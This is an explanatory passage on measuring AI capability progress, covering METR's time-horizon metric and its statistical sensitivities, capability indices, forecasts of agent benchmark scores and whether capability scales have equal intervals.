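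Part of the index's rise in 2024 could come from the choice of benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 on test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and developers began to train models specifically for these skills at about the same time. Adding such benchmarks shifts the index's measure of capability towards what the new models do best. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without improving them across the board.

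### Human working time as a scale

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR measures length by how long people take, which ties the scale to something outside the tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

The formula is again the logistic one. In the version that METR (2026) gives, a model with horizon h completes a task of human length t with probability

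p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here log h takes the place of ability and log t the place of difficulty, and β is the steepness of the model's curve. The length that a model completes with some other probability p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With β = 0.6, it is a tenth.

A model with a horizon of two hours has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but not on every one of them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve is largely an average over tasks that a model either can or can't do, so it could hide many small thresholds.

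The estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on how METR analyses the data. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. It fell despite the better record because a few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks.

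A few tasks can also change a model's estimated horizon substantially. Without the public tasks in the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. METR scores these optimisation tasks as pass or fail, so a moderate improvement that crosses the passing mark could produce a jump like this. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which included the horizons of the leading models of 2025.

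The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the leading horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds a bias in the other direction, because METR averages only successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

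Most of these errors matter less for the trend than for any one horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic axis would move up without changing slope. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend as well. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the measured times on those tasks would be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this with the public data.

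Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a bend in the scale itself. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from its human length. In their model, difficulty is

θ_i = f(log T_i) + family effect + task effect

where T_i is the human time and f can be any rising curve, while METR's formula requires a straight line. (Here θ stands for the difficulty of a task.) The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So a horizon can grow from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it takes to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

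Progress could therefore be accelerating even if METR's plot shows a straight line. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and o1 reached about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so the leading models crossed most of the flat region in that time. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate afterwards, the models were overcoming more difficulty per month than before. Nguyen and Fithian dispute only that each doubling represents the same amount of progress, not that horizons have grown exponentially.

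### The ceiling in 2026

METR's suite ran short of hard tasks during 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so little was left to set an upper limit on its estimate. That estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

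On 20 November, METR published a new evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

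Extending a suite raises its ceiling, but the added tasks may not be as hard per hour of human time as the old ones. If they are harder, horizon growth will seem to slow down when models reach them, and if they are easier, it will seem to speed up.

The same scale gives much lower values on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite in February. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such figures as evidence that METR's trend overstates both the level and the growth of what AI can do in practice. The difference in level is clear, but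 the difference in growth is less certain because OpenAI's tasks, human times and judgments of success are all estimates, and researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, from less detailed data. The trends were also roughly exponential, but the horizons differed widely between areas. A curve that mixed several areas could therefore bend just because the mix changed.

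### Predicting one benchmark from others

If models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together, an evaluator can use some of them to predict another. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models, to published scores for dozens of models from different families. Within a family, these combinations rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

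They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict scores on the task of interest from the combinations. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger models well, including on some tasks that had seemed to emerge suddenly and on some agent tasks. Because the method puts general ability on the horizontal axis, it can combine model families whose compute is not comparable. It is also useful for checking jumps. If scores on a task jump when plotted against compute but rise smoothly against general ability, the cause probably affects many tasks at once.

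In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used a similar two-step method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used release dates to predict chatbots' ratings in head-to-head votes, then used those ratings to predict agents' benchmark scores. They forecast that at the beginning of 2026, agents with simple software would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

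The forecasts were too high for the best agents and too low for simple ones. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast for the best agents, while agents with little more than a command line had passed 70%. The gap between simple and elaborate agent software was about ten points instead of the expected 33. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, as it was for simple agents, because it ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

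### What changes along the horizontal axis

Developers of the leading closed models usually don't publish training compute, so researchers mostly plot both the ECI and METR's time horizon against release date. These plots can't show why the pace changed. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but it could reach that conclusion only because Anthropic gave it access to internal information. Release dates also depend on company decisions. If a developer holds a model back for six months and then releases a better one, steady improvement inside the company looks from outside like a pause followed by a jump.

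The agent software can change between points on a curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its software for o1 and o1-preview. For newer models, METR chooses among several agent programs on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures the model didn't cause and checks whether the model had enough tokens. This makes the comparison fairer in one sense, since a strong model shouldn't fail because of a bad tool. But each point then measures a model together with its software and token budget, so a curve can rise because those were chosen better.

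Revising the task set can change the estimates for old models as well as new ones. When METR (2026) introduced a larger suite and new testing infrastructure in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR could distinguish the effect of the revision from real progress because it retested old models. A plot that used the old suite for old models and the new one for new models would have shown a break at the changeover.

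Contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions or answers during training, usually favours newer models, since more of the benchmark is online by the time developers train them. Partly for this reason, METR compared results with and without its public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also does well on optimisation problems elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer who knows the tasks' topics can train on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Leaving out the public tasks wouldn't reveal this.

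### Scales without equal intervals

Even if every model took the same tests under the same conditions, an evaluator would need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement to say that progress has sped up. Adding a kilogram is the same change whether the load weighed 1 kilogram or 100. Critics argue that no measure of AI capability has this property.

In item response theory, the choice of the logistic curve determines the intervals. In OpenAI's figures, success rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks between March and October. These gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the gain on the longer tasks is 22% larger in log-odds and 4% larger in the transformed success rate F. The data can't determine which comparison is right, because all three scales preserve the order of the scores.

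Hours lead to odd conclusions as a unit of capability, even though they look like a more natural choice. Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2. If each hour of horizon were an equal amount of capability, the two months between those models would have brought as much progress as the whole history of AI before them. Taking logarithms avoids this by counting those two months as one doubling among many. But the exponential curve then becomes a straight line, so it no longer supports the claim that capability itself is growing exponentially.

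The length of a task also depends on who does it. A less experienced person may need several times as long, and the ratio is probably larger for harder problems. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady progress through harder tasks would produce exponential growth in the horizon, so the curve would partly reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related point that the horizon may add little information beyond the share of tasks a model completes.

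The objection is strongest against claims about the size or speed of progress in general. It is weaker when people care about the unit itself, as an employer might care about hours of work. Forecasting also doesn't need equal intervals. If a line on some scale correctly predicts the next model's success on a task, the line is useful even if the scale is arbitrary.

Tests for a break differ greatly in how well they survive a stretch of the vertical axis:

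| Finding | After a smooth stretch that keeps the order of scores |
|---|---|
| A gradual change of slope | Can appear, disappear or move |
| A sharp corner | Stays at the same place, but its size changes |
| A gap in the curve | Stays |
| An empty range between two groups of training runs | Stays, but its relative width changes |
| A decline followed by a rise | Stays |
| The time or compute between two models with equal scores | Stays |

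Most published claims of acceleration belong in the first row, because the data aren't enough to distinguish a corner from a gradual bend. The smooth power-law account is an example. In the earlier case of a five-token answer with α = 0.5, F falls by 1.15 with every tenfold increase in model size. Over successive tenfold increases, the log-odds of success on the same answers rise by 3.6, then 1.8, then 1.3. An evaluator who used item response theory would report that progress was slowing, while one who used F would report no change in the rate of progress.

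Comparisons along the horizontal axis avoid the problem. If open-weight models took twelve months to match closed ones in 2024 and six in 2026, the lag would have halved on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. This is partly a horizontal comparison, but they derived the estimate from a fit that depends on the intervals of their index.

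Even a sharp corner in a trend is reliable evidence of a real change only if the scale stretches smoothly, and a scale joined from several benchmarks may not. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that a scale can itself have a bend, and a similar bend can appear wherever one set of tasks replaces another. An evaluator who finds a corner on a joined scale should therefore check whether it falls at one of these changeovers. Refitting the scale several times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, would show whether the corner depends on a single benchmark.
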